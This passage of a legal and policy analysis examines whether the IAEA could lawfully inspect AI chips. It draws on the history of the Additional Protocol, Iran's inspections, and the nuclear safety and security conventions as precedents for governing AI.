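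A parliament that has not approved a few extra Board seats in 27 years is unlikely to approve inspections of its technology industry quickly. Governments might move faster on AI because they would see more at stake, but many would also find more to dislike.

### How the NPT used the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem. Under its Article III, each party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. As If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out, the treaty left the details of inspections to these agreements between each state and the agency. The parties did not have to amend the IAEA Statute.

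Article III.A.5 of the Statute, written in 1956, made this possible. It authorises the agency to apply safeguards to its own projects, to arrangements between states if the parties ask, and to a single state's atomic energy work if that state asks. The NPT required its parties to ask, which turned an optional service into the agency's most important job.

This limits the NPT's value as a precedent for AI. The NPT's negotiators needed both an existing agency and a Statute that already covered the subject. If governments concluded a treaty on AI chips and named the IAEA as inspector, the agency's current Statute probably would not cover those chips.

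### A request to count AI chips

Suppose a state wants to show its neighbours that it is not secretly training very large AI models. It invites IAEA inspectors to count the AI chips in its data centres, compare the total with its purchase records, and return every few months. If the state consents to all of this, can the agency lawfully accept?

The IAEA's written powers provide little basis for work on AI. Both objectives in Article II of its Statute concern atomic energy, and so do the functions in Article III, which include supporting research, supplying materials, training scientists, applying safeguards and writing safety standards. The clause on requests by a single state covers only that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy". A supercomputer that simulates reactor cores might qualify, as might a reactor that powers a data centre, but counting the chips in an ordinary data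 centre would not.

A determined lawyer could argue that two passages in the text extend to AI. The phrase "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" is not directly followed by a reference to atomic energy, so two states that agreed to limit their AI chips could argue that the agency may verify their arrangement. Article XX defines "source material" as a list of uranium and thorium products plus such other material as the Board may determine, which, read alone, could include silicon.

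Both arguments would probably fail under the method the Court used in 1996. Judges would read the clauses in context, which is nuclear throughout. Article XII, for example, gives inspectors rights so that they can account for fissionable material. The argument about multilateral arrangements is the more plausible of the two, but it would let the IAEA verify any agreement on any subject, including fishing quotas and missiles. Nothing in Article II suggests that the IAEA's founders wanted that.

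Implied powers do not give the agency authority to count AI chips either. It would have to show that it cannot perform its nuclear duties without counting them, and it has performed those duties since 1957 without doing so. It could argue that AI might help someone design a weapon, but a similar argument failed for WHO, because a subject does not come within an organisation's powers just by affecting its purpose.

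The state's consent does not give the agency the power to inspect AI. It removes any objection that inspectors are intruding on the state's sovereignty, but the other members have not consented to the agency spending its staff and money on AI. The whole membership normally pays for safeguards, minus whatever the agency can recover under its agreements with particular states. If the requesting state offered to pay the full bill, other members would be less likely to complain, but the agency would still lack the power. A favourable vote in the Board would not create it either, since the Board has authority only to carry out the agency's functions under the Statute.

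Five courses remain:

- **Amend Articles II and III.** This is the cleanest solution in law and, on the record since 1999, very slow.
- **Conclude an AI treaty that names the IAEA, and amend the Statute to match.** The treaty would bind its parties to accept inspections, and the amendment would let the agency carry them out. The treaty alone would leave the agency's authority in doubt, especially if many IAEA members stayed outside it.
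- **Let practice settle the question.** If the Board and the General Conference accepted the request by consensus and renewed it for years, their conduct might establish that the members now read the Statute more broadly. This depends on nobody objecting. An objecting state could also invoke Article XVII, under which disputes over the Statute that negotiation cannot settle go to the ICJ, unless the parties agree on another method.
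- **Create a separate AI body and connect it to the IAEA.** Article XVI allows the Board, with the General Conference's approval, to make agreements with organisations whose work is related to the agency's own. The two bodies could exchange methods and perhaps share services, while the AI body held the legal authority to inspect.
- **Ask for advice only.** The agency can explain how it counts, seals and monitors nuclear material, since that is knowledge about its own field. The state could then hire auditors to apply the same methods to chips. Its neighbours would have to trust the auditors, without an IAEA finding to rely on.

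The list does not include an optional protocol because a protocol must be attached to an existing agreement. States' safeguards agreements under the NPT exist exclusively to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. A protocol on AI chips would fall outside that purpose, like the original request.

Practice is the most tempting of the five because it needs no ratification and can start small, but it would also be the easiest to overturn. WHO's 1993 resolution failed partly because some members had opposed it from the start, and the votes on Iran show that the IAEA's Board divides easily when great-power interests are involved.

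### The CTBTO and WHO

The same request would fail at the CTBTO. Its treaty concerns nuclear explosions, and its stations collect no data on chips. States cannot propose amendments until the treaty enters into force, and even then a single negative vote at the amendment conference would defeat a proposal. Until entry into force, the Preparatory Commission's job is to get the monitoring system ready, and signatories who wanted it to inspect data centres would have to give it a different job. They could more easily agree on new uses for data that the stations already collect, as they did for tsunami warnings.

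WHO could not count the chips either, since none of its 22 functions connects a stock of processors with health. But its constitution lets the Health Assembly set standards for diagnostic procedures, and that power could plausibly extend to software that reads X-rays. Such standards would be regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it, WHO could respond to the outbreak as it would to any other.

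Under the Court's 1996 reasoning, however, WHO could not claim authority over how the developer had trained the model, because it would respond to the outbreak in the same way whether or not the training had been lawful. A future court might see more merit in Weeramantry's point about prevention if safeguards in the model were the only practical defence against such a pathogen. The 1996 majority answered that WHO may take only those preventive measures that fall within the functions its members gave it.

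## How the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers by protocol

IAEA inspectors have much wider rights than they had in 1990, although the agency's members have never amended the articles of the Statute that define its work. They gained these rights through the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement. The protocol is a precedent for introducing AI inspections without amending a founding treaty, but governments agreed to it only after safeguards had failed badly.

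### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for states without nuclear weapons. These agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s (INFCIRC/153) that gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In practice, inspectors checked the material that the state had declared.

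After the Gulf War of 1991, a Security Council resolution gave the agency far greater rights in Iraq, and its inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and build nuclear weapons. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, explains how Iraq had hidden it. At the Al Tuwaitha research centre, the agency inspected two research reactors and a fuel laboratory that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested enrichment equipment in other buildings on the same site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. Even inside the declared facilities, inspectors could normally go only to "strategic points" agreed with the government.

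Some of Iraq's work did not break the reporting rules. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, but the rules did not cover uranium at such an early stage of processing. The countries that exported centrifuge parts to Iraq had no duty to tell the agency. Iraq was also building several large plants, which it had to declare only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

The agency could have asked for a special inspection, which allows access beyond the usual places. But the Director General needed a compelling case to put to the Board, and governments with relevant intelligence did not share it. In the year before the war, some governments were intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme without telling the agency.

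The agency soon sought a special inspection in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign, but the agency's samples indicated several campaigns. American satellite images then showed two disguised structures that looked like stores for radioactive waste. North Korea refused the inspection, and in 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The agency had detected the deception with its existing powers, though Rosenthal and colleagues think this was easier because the suspect activities took place at or next to declared facilities.

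### Programme 93+2

In late 1993 the IAEA's secretariat began Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards that was meant to take two years. Governments wanted inspectors to be able to detect undeclared activities, but several worried about how far this would go. Germany feared the agency would look like an international police force.

The secretariat's lawyers sorted the proposals by whether the agency already had the power to carry them out. Part 1 contained the measures they thought existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared facilities, monitoring equipment remotely and studying satellite images and published sources. The Board took note of these plans in June 1995, and the agency went ahead without any parliament having to ratify them. By the end of June 1997, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards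 System* (1997), inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants and at 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material.

Part 2 contained the measures that went beyond existing agreements, above all access to places that states had not declared as nuclear facilities. The Board considered whether it could declare a broader interpretation of the agreements. The secretariat accepted that the Board could read the texts liberally but advised caution, because each safeguards agreement is a contract with a particular state and the agency cannot reinterpret it alone. The secretariat also rejected relying on voluntary permission, which a state could withdraw at any time, and wanted a new legal instrument with each state.

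The IAEA could reasonably have argued that it already had implied powers to use stronger inspection methods. It had a duty to cover all nuclear material in a state, the Board confirmed in 1995 that this included checking for undeclared material, and experience in Iraq had shown that inspectors could not do so from strategic points alone. The agency still asked states for their consent. A secretariat this cautious about new methods for its oldest task would have far less reason to claim implied powers over data centres.

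A committee open to all members drafted the protocol in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997, with 61 states taking part. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues credit American leadership, steady technical work by the secretariat, and the nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. Iraq's lack of influence on the discussions after its defeat also helped.

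Some of the secretariat's ideas were left out of the final protocol. An early version would have required states to describe commercial, industrial and military activities near their nuclear sites. Other ideas would have covered trade in dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary uses. Brazil objected that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might face inspection. The final lists of equipment contain no dual-use items.

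### What the protocol adds

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept the whole model text if it joins the protocol. Within 180 days it sends the agency a broad description of its nuclear activities, which it updates every year. The declaration covers uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and plans for the next ten years. The state also reports where companies make certain items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and reports its exports of listed equipment every quarter. Some of these activities can be early signs of a secret programme, because engineers must build and test centrifuges before they put uranium into them.

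Inspectors can then visit places outside the declared facilities. The protocol calls this complementary access, and the grounds for it depend on the place:

- On a nuclear site, inspectors can go anywhere, on a selective basis, to make sure that nothing is undeclared.
- At factories and laboratories in the state's declaration, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.
- At any other location, they can take environmental samples for the same reason. If the samples do not settle the matter, they can look around and measure radiation.

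The agency's right of access to undeclared locations is limited. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency, for example by opening an adjacent location. The agency must let the state explain an inconsistency before asking for access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

Inspectors give at least 24 hours' written notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see a different building with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the history, write that during the negotiations Syria and Saudi Arabia wanted at least 48 or even 72 hours, while the secretariat reported that 15 minutes had worked consistently in field trials. Short notice matters most on nuclear sites, where a government might otherwise have time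 to clear out a room.

Environmental sampling gives these visits much of their value. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, air or water, and laboratories look for traces of nuclear material, down to individual particles. The technique proved effective in Iraq after the war. Under the protocol, inspectors can use it at locations the agency specifies, but they cannot sample whole regions until the Board approves the method.

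| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) | With the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the facilities that use it | Also mines, related research, buildings on nuclear sites, makers and exports of listed equipment, future plans |
| Where inspectors can go | Normally strategic points in declared facilities; elsewhere by special inspection | Anywhere on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and further locations for sampling |
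| Notice | Depends on the type of inspection; some can be unannounced | 24 hours, or two hours or less on a site where inspectors are already working |
| Environmental sampling | Only where inspectors already have access | Also at other locations the agency specifies |
| Protection of secrets | Limited arrangements, such as a separate accounting area around a sensitive process | Managed access at the state's request |
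| How a state comes to accept it | The NPT requires it of states without nuclear weapons | The state decides |

### Managed access

States would not have opened so many places to inspectors without some protection for their secrets. Managed access provides that protection by limiting what inspectors see or take away while still letting them answer the question that brought them there. In 1993 the agency's expert advisers suggested borrowing the idea from the new Chemical Weapons Convention. India objected that the convention was too recent to copy, and Mexico argued that it belonged to a different field. The secretariat left managed access out of its first draft of the protocol, then added it to the second.

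The committee argued mostly about which reasons a state could give for limiting inspectors' access. Germany wanted to protect all classified information, but the Netherlands replied that a state could then classify whatever it liked. The final text allows three reasons: to stop the spread of information that could help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical security requirements, and to protect commercially sensitive information. Germany's example of a security problem was a site map that must not leave the premises.

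The state decides what counts as commercially sensitive, but managed access cannot prevent inspectors from doing what the agency decides is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Greece wanted the text to state the agency's role explicitly, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it that way. The agency must also keep commercial and industrial secrets confidential, under rules that the Board approves and reviews.

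Governments have added protections of their own. Under the U.S. Code, protocol inspections in the United States do not cover pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the protocol requires it.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Australia signed the first protocol on 23 September 1997. By March 2009, 90 NPT members had one in force, and another 36 had signed one or obtained the Board's approval. By 2025, 143 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization*, a student conference briefing by Thomas and White that cites the Director General. The pace fell from nearly eight states a year before March 2009 to a little over three a year afterwards.

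Coverage was more uneven than the total suggests, because states with little or nothing to inspect add more to the count than to security. In March 2009, six NPT members without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility but no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, had taken no action on a protocol.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, some states without nuclear weapons argue that comprehensive safeguards are already sufficient (NTI, 2021). The nuclear-weapon states, which are not subject to comprehensive safeguards themselves, repeatedly call for universal acceptance of the protocol. Developing countries objected to this inequality during the negotiations and insisted that the new measures should apply to everyone. The inequality remains because the protocol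 allows each nuclear-weapon state to choose the measures it accepts.

### Iran and the withdrawal of consent

Iran signed its protocol on 18 December 2003 and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it. Iran stopped applying it in 2006, after the Board reported the country to the Security Council. It agreed to apply the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal. The model text allows a state to apply the protocol provisionally before it enters into force, which helps a willing government start early but leaves the agency with little protection if the government changes its mind. In 1995, the secretariat had warned against relying on that kind of permission.

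The years of access still produced evidence. The IAEA (2023) reports that it found processed uranium particles at three undeclared locations, one in 2019 and two in 2020, and was still asking Iran to explain them in 2023. The Board's non-compliance finding in June 2025 also concerned undeclared sites, so samples can create problems for a government long after it stops admitting inspectors.

Ordinary inspections continued after Iran stopped applying the protocol, because its comprehensive safeguards agreement remained binding. For four years, inspectors kept more access than the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, had predicted. It said they would lose access to Iran's facilities and nuclear materials without a nuclear deal. Before the attacks of June 2025, the agency could still estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms.

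Since then the dispute has been about access that Iran owes under its binding agreement. On 15 November 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suggested that the agency had probably made its request to find out how well American weapons had worked. Six days earlier, a foreign ministry spokesman had said that Iran was still meeting its obligations to the agency.

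Inspectors do not know what happened to the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, which would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, and Iran says they also saw several undamaged sites in late 2025, including the Tehran research reactor. The agency is also worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Iran told the agency about the plant shortly before the 2025 war, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

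Iran's case supports two conclusions about consent. A government that applies a protocol provisionally can stop without leaving a treaty. Ratification makes stopping a breach that the Board can report, but does not by itself get inspectors in. The bombing makes Iran an extreme case, and its fear of further attacks is not merely a pretext, but a state that wanted to hide something could give the same reason for refusing inspections.

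### What an AI protocol would lack

The Additional Protocol is weaker evidence that mandates can expand than it first appears. It gave inspectors better means of checking nuclear material, which was already their job, in states that had mostly accepted safeguards decades earlier. It shows that members will strengthen an inspectorate after an embarrassing failure, but not that they will extend its work to a different technology.

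The protocol also depends heavily on the safeguards agreement it supplements. Under its first article, that agreement applies to anything the protocol doesn't cover, and it already deals with inspectors' legal immunity and with reports of non-compliance to the Security Council. An AI protocol would have no such agreement to build on, so its negotiators would have to write one as well. The agency also has no existing AI powers to stretch while governments negotiate the rest, as it did with its nuclear powers in Part 1 of Programme 93+2.

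The existing protocol offers no clear way to cover AI. Article 8 allows a state to offer inspectors access to additional locations, and the agency must make every reasonable effort to act on the offer, but the underlying safeguards agreement covers only nuclear material. Even if the Board could declare silicon a "source material", which is far-fetched, the addition would count under the protocol only in states that accepted it.

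Negotiators would also need to agree on what states must declare. The nuclear lists are exact. They define a hot cell, for example, as having a volume of at least six cubic metres and shielding equivalent to half a metre of concrete. An AI list could name chips, data centres, training runs or finished models, and each choice would cover different activities. The protocol's negotiators kept dual-use goods off their lists, but AI chips are dual-use, since those that train a dangerous model can also run a weather forecast or a search engine. Every country with a computer industry would make Brazil's complaint about a hundred suppliers.

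The IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's lists of activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group, and the changes take effect four months later without new ratification. Negotiators could give an AI body the same power over chip types or compute thresholds, which would otherwise go out of date quickly. States would probably insist on limits on this power, since a small change to a threshold could bring many more companies under inspection.

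### What it could borrow

Managed access is the most useful part of the protocol to copy for AI. An operator could let inspectors count chips and read power records without revealing model weights, customer data or training methods. As under the protocol, the operator's government would decide what was secret, and the inspectorate would decide what it had to check.

The arrangement works best when inspectors can answer their question without learning the secret. They can check whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level without studying its centrifuge design, and counting chips is similar. Checking whether a company has trained a model with dangerous abilities is harder, because the evidence may be the training data, code and test results that the company most wants to protect. American law generally keeps research data out of protocol inspections. Wasil and colleagues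 note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. They expect governments to accept transparency over AI in proportion to the danger they perceive.

Each Additional Protocol takes effect for its own state, with no minimum number of members, so Australia did not have to wait for other states, unlike the test-ban treaty's signatories. An AI protocol with optional entry could also start small, with a few governments accepting inspections, finding out what works and inviting others to join.

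The drawback of a protocol is that states choose whether to accept its inspections. A nuclear protocol is useful even if some important states stay out, because dozens of countries have nuclear facilities and each new member removes one source of doubt. An AI protocol could have 143 members, but without the United States and China, its inspectors would lack access to most of the companies that prompted governments to write it.

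## How the IAEA took on nuclear safety and nuclear security

The IAEA's work on nuclear safety and nuclear security is a better test than the Additional Protocol of how far a mandate can be extended. Both began as modest advisory services and grew into large programmes after disasters unrelated to safeguards, and members did not amend the Statute for either.

### Accidents, intruders and governments

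Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting the harm when one happens. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate, unauthorized acts. Safeguards are meant to detect whether a government has diverted nuclear material to weapons. At a pool of spent reactor fuel, a safety engineer checks whether the cooling pumps could fail, a security officer checks whether an intruder could disable them, and a safeguards inspector counts the fuel in case the state has removed some for a bomb.

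The IAEA has much less authority over nuclear safety and security than over safeguards. It verifies states' compliance under safeguards, but in security it provides services to states that ask for them. Anita Nilsson, who ran the agency's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, calls security solely a national responsibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025). Similarly, the company that holds a plant's licence has the main responsibility for its safety, and a national regulator supervises the company.

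Writing safety standards is one of the agency's functions under Article III of the Statute, so safety was part of its work from the beginning. The article does not mention nuclear security by name. The agency nonetheless began giving states occasional training in physical protection, such as guards, barriers and alarms, in the early 1970s, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Plan* page.

### Two conventions in five months

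Preparation for the treaties that followed Chernobyl began after an earlier accident. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor partly melted down. The same kind of valve had already stuck at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the US nuclear regulator, describes these events in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022).

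No new treaty resulted, but the IAEA began sending teams to review how plants were run, a service it still offers. In 1983 it extended an existing system for sharing incident reports to its members with nuclear power. A group of experts also wrote two sets of voluntary guidelines, one on emergency assistance and one on which accidents states should report. The agency published them in 1984 and 1985.

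On 26 April 1986, operators lost control of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test. Raised radiation readings in Sweden alerted other governments before Moscow did. In early May the Soviet government invited the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, to visit, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said he was open to stronger international rules. Experts met in July to work on the texts of two conventions, which a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted on 26 September, five months after the accident.

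The Early Notification Convention requires a state to notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the release, the weather and its protective measures. The IAEA must pass the notification on. Only three states had to consent before the convention took effect (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986), so it was in force by 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, including WHO.

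The Assistance Convention took effect the following February. Its parties tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could offer in an emergency, but each decides whether and on what terms to help when a request arrives.

Burns gives several reasons for the speed of the negotiations. Negotiators left out the harder question of how safe a reactor must be, which would have turned into an argument about Soviet designs. They had the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 to work from. They also used very loose wording, which the nuclear lawyer Carlton Stoiber has described as full of "weasel words". The state where the accident happens judges whether it could matter to other states, and a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins. Some lawyers doubt that the convention would have made the Soviet Union report Chernobyl, had it been in force in April 1986.

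That criticism is fair, but the convention still brought modest, practical gains that a government could accept within months. Parties must keep a contact point open at all hours, and the IAEA must circulate the information it receives, even if a government would rather keep it quiet.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Agreeing on a nuclear safety convention was harder and took eight more years. Members of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety in 1990, and the IAEA held it in September 1991. A group of experts open to all IAEA members then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. In June 1994, representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety without a vote. It entered into force in October 1996, after 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one working reactor.

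Jankowitsch and Flakus, who both worked for the agency at the time, report in *International convention on nuclear safety* that the experts limited the convention to civil nuclear power plants on land and preferred general principles to technical details. The experts agreed that it should have an "incentive character", meaning that it would encourage states to improve rather than punish them. Even the toughest article, on old reactors, is flexible about timing. States must upgrade unsafe plants, or plan to close them if they cannot, but the timing may take account of energy needs and of the social and economic impact.

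Review by other governments takes the place of inspection. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the cycle, which normally takes three years:

1. Each state submits a national report at least seven and a half months before the review meeting.
2. The other parties read it and send questions, up to four months before the meeting.
3. The state posts its answers up to one month before.
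4. Officials present and discuss the report at the meeting in Vienna, in confidence.

The agency organises the meetings, relays documents and can give technical advice, but it does not grade the reports. Since the seventh review meeting, in 2017, it has published each report after the meeting unless the state that submitted it objects. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024.

Other bodies can put more pressure on reactor operators. After Chernobyl, Western governments wanted the oldest Soviet-designed reactors closed. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to shut theirs when they joined the European Union, which has helped to pay for the work. EU membership was a strong enough incentive for them to close power stations, and the convention offers nothing comparable.

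### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. That September the IAEA's General Conference endorsed an action plan on nuclear safety, which encouraged but did not require states with nuclear plants to invite regular review missions. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set firmer requirements for preventing large radioactive releases at both existing and new plants. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has similar aims but is not legally binding.

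The EU went further through its nuclear community, Euratom, which amended its binding safety directive in 2014 and gave member states until 2017 to write the changes into national law. Euratom could do this because its members had given it the power to make law. IAEA members did not give the agency that power, even after a third major accident.

### Security after September 2001

Governments adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979, and it took effect in 1987. It obliges its parties to protect nuclear material during international transport and to treat theft of it as a crime, but it set no standard of protection for material that stayed inside a country. States began discussing that gap in 1999, and in May 2001 a meeting of experts recommended an amendment.

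After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the gap looked far more dangerous. Within days the General Conference asked the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to review all the agency's work against nuclear terrorism. In November the Board told him to proceed urgently wherever he had funding. In March 2002 the Board approved the agency's first nuclear security plan in principle.

Much of the plan expanded help that the agency already offered and that states could decline. According to the IAEA's August 2002 progress report, *Nuclear Security*, its teams had advised Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Romania on physical protection. Staff had also run workshops on defining the attackers a facility must be able to resist, trained border officers to detect radioactive material, and helped Georgia recover two powerful radioactive sources that were no longer under official control.

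Safety improves when operators tell each other about their failures, but a detailed account of a weak point may help a saboteur. The agency had to set up new confidentiality rules in 2002 to reconcile openness about failures with security.

### Who would pay, and who would decide

Members could not agree on how to finance the plan, so the Board funded the new work through a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund. The secretariat wanted about $12 million a year, plus $20 million a year for urgent cases. The first pledges were $1 million from the United States, $500,000 from Japan, and €14,000 from Slovenia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had promised $1.2 million a few months earlier. By August 2002 the fund had received $3.4 million, and parts of the programme, such as further work on transport, had no money.

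The Board intended to review this arrangement after a year or two, but kept it. It has since approved further plans, the latest on the agency's list in 2021, and the IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* page still describes voluntary contributions as vital. A programme that began as an emergency measure has therefore lasted more than twenty years without a secure income. Donors gain influence because they can stop paying without winning a vote, which is one reason critics link voluntary money with mandate creep.

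Developing countries worried that new security work might draw on the same donors as the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, since both depended largely on voluntary contributions. Many of these countries had joined the agency for the programme, which helps with things like cancer treatment, crops and water supplies. ElBaradei promised that security work would not come at the expense of technical cooperation, and said the programme would need extra funds if it took on any security tasks. Priorities still differed at a later IAEA conference in Algiers, where African leaders spoke of their right to develop nuclear technology, while Nilsson, then head of the security office, talked about the resources needed to stop smuggling, according to World Nuclear News' *International donations to nuclear security*.

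Governments also guarded their control over security at home. When the Board approved the 2002 plan, ElBaradei assured it that the new activities would not "diminish the primary responsibility of the State". The negotiations on the amended convention show how strictly states meant this. The experts who recommended the amendment had ruled out several subjects in advance:

- a duty to report to other states on physical protection;
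- peer review;
- any duty to apply the IAEA's own recommendations;
- compulsory international oversight;
- military material and facilities.

Nuclear security has less outside scrutiny than nuclear safety, for which states accepted both reporting and peer review in 1994. A government can publish a summary of its reactor inspections without much risk, but few would disclose weaknesses in their guard forces.

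The parties adopted the amendment in 2005. It covers material in domestic use, storage and transport, adds protection against sabotage, and sets out twelve principles that states must apply as far as reasonable and practicable. It needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, which took until May 2016. By April 2025, 137 of the convention's 165 parties had ratified it.

The UN Security Council moved faster, with resolutions 1373 (2001) on terrorism and 1540 (2004) on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Both bind every state because the Council adopted them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The IAEA took no part in drafting them, although its Board later treated them as part of the legal basis for its security work. The agency's advice therefore helps states meet duties that the Council imposed.

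| Instrument | Time from the shock | Does it bind? | Who pays | What the IAEA can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 5 months to adoption, 6 to entry into force | Yes, its parties | States for their own monitoring; the IAEA for relaying notices | Nothing |
| Assistance Convention | 5 months, then 10 | Yes, but each state decides whether to help | The helping state, or the state it helps | Nothing |
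| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years, then 10½ | Yes, on principles and reporting | States for their reports; the IAEA for running meetings | Nothing |
| Nuclear security plan and fund | 6 months | No | Voluntary donors | Nothing |
| Amended physical protection convention | Nearly 4 years, then nearly 15 | Yes, states that ratify | Each state | Nothing |

### Zaporizhzhia

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. War does not fit neatly into the IAEA's categories of safety and security. Its safety rules are written for sites that the operator controls, and its security guidance deals with criminals and terrorists. The amended physical protection convention expressly leaves the conduct of armed forces in a conflict to humanitarian law.

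The agency acted without a new legal instrument. Grossi set out seven conditions for running a nuclear plant safely in wartime, including a reliable off-site power supply and staff who can work without undue pressure. In September 2022 he led a team to Zaporizhzhia, and the agency has kept experts there since. They report on shelling, power cuts and the state of the equipment. They need both armies' cooperation to enter and leave, and they cannot order either army to stop firing.

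Their presence, still one of the most striking things the IAEA has done outside safeguards, gave governments an independent account of a plant that two warring states described in contradictory terms. Members have accepted the work as part of the agency's business, and the Board's agenda for March 2026 lists "nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine" as a single item (IAEA, 2026). Grossi has since applied the same approach elsewhere. In June 2026, he told the Board about a drone strike that had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates and made the plant rely on diesel generators (IAEA, 2026).

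### AI inside nuclear facilities

The IAEA develops its own AI tools and also has to deal with AI at nuclear facilities, where a tool that helps run or guard a plant can fail and an attacker can use AI.

Nilsson gives examples of both. Image recognition could help guards spot intruders, but forged biometric data could let an intruder through the gate. An attacker could use AI to estimate how long guards would take to respond. False information could also distort a government's assessment of the threat, and therefore the design of the whole protection system. She was more sceptical about robots. In April 2025 she wrote that the steps an unmanned vehicle would need to get into a secure area of a plant looked overwhelming, though she wanted experts to study the scenario closely. A year later, the drone at Barakah hit electrical equipment, which is an easier target than a reactor.

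When Nilsson wrote, the IAEA had published three documents on computer security at nuclear facilities, one in 2011 and two in 2021. None deals specifically with AI, and following them is voluntary. Nilsson argues that the amended physical protection convention already covers AI, because it requires states to base protection on the threats they face and to build several layers of defence. This reading is reasonable and avoids years of negotiation over a new amendment. But it leaves a careless government free to conclude that AI poses no threat, and the convention has no review procedure that would expose the mistake.

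The IAEA could go fairly far in addressing AI at nuclear plants without legal difficulty. It could advise plant operators on testing an AI system before connecting it to a control room, and its review teams could ask to see the results. If an AI system caused a radioactive release that could harm another country, the Early Notification Convention would apply as it would to any other accident. IAEA advice might also influence AI developers indirectly, since an operator could refuse to buy a model whose developer would not answer safety questions.

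It would not give the agency any authority over those developers. Its advice applies to them only as suppliers to a nuclear plant, and most of their customers have nothing to do with one. The same limit applies to a data centre powered by a neighbouring reactor, an arrangement technology companies increasingly want. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a nuclear installation includes facilities on the same site only if they store, handle or treat radioactive material and are directly related to running the plant. The agency could properly concern itself with a computer link between the reactor and the data centre, but not with which models the company trains there.

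### What a shock can add

Chernobyl and September 2001 support the idea that a shock can quickly add to an international body's work. They also show that a subject's falling within the body's field is not enough for this to happen. Reactor design was as much a part of the IAEA's field as accident reporting, yet states took eight years to agree on general principles for it. Rules on protecting nuclear material within a state's own borders took even longer to become binding.

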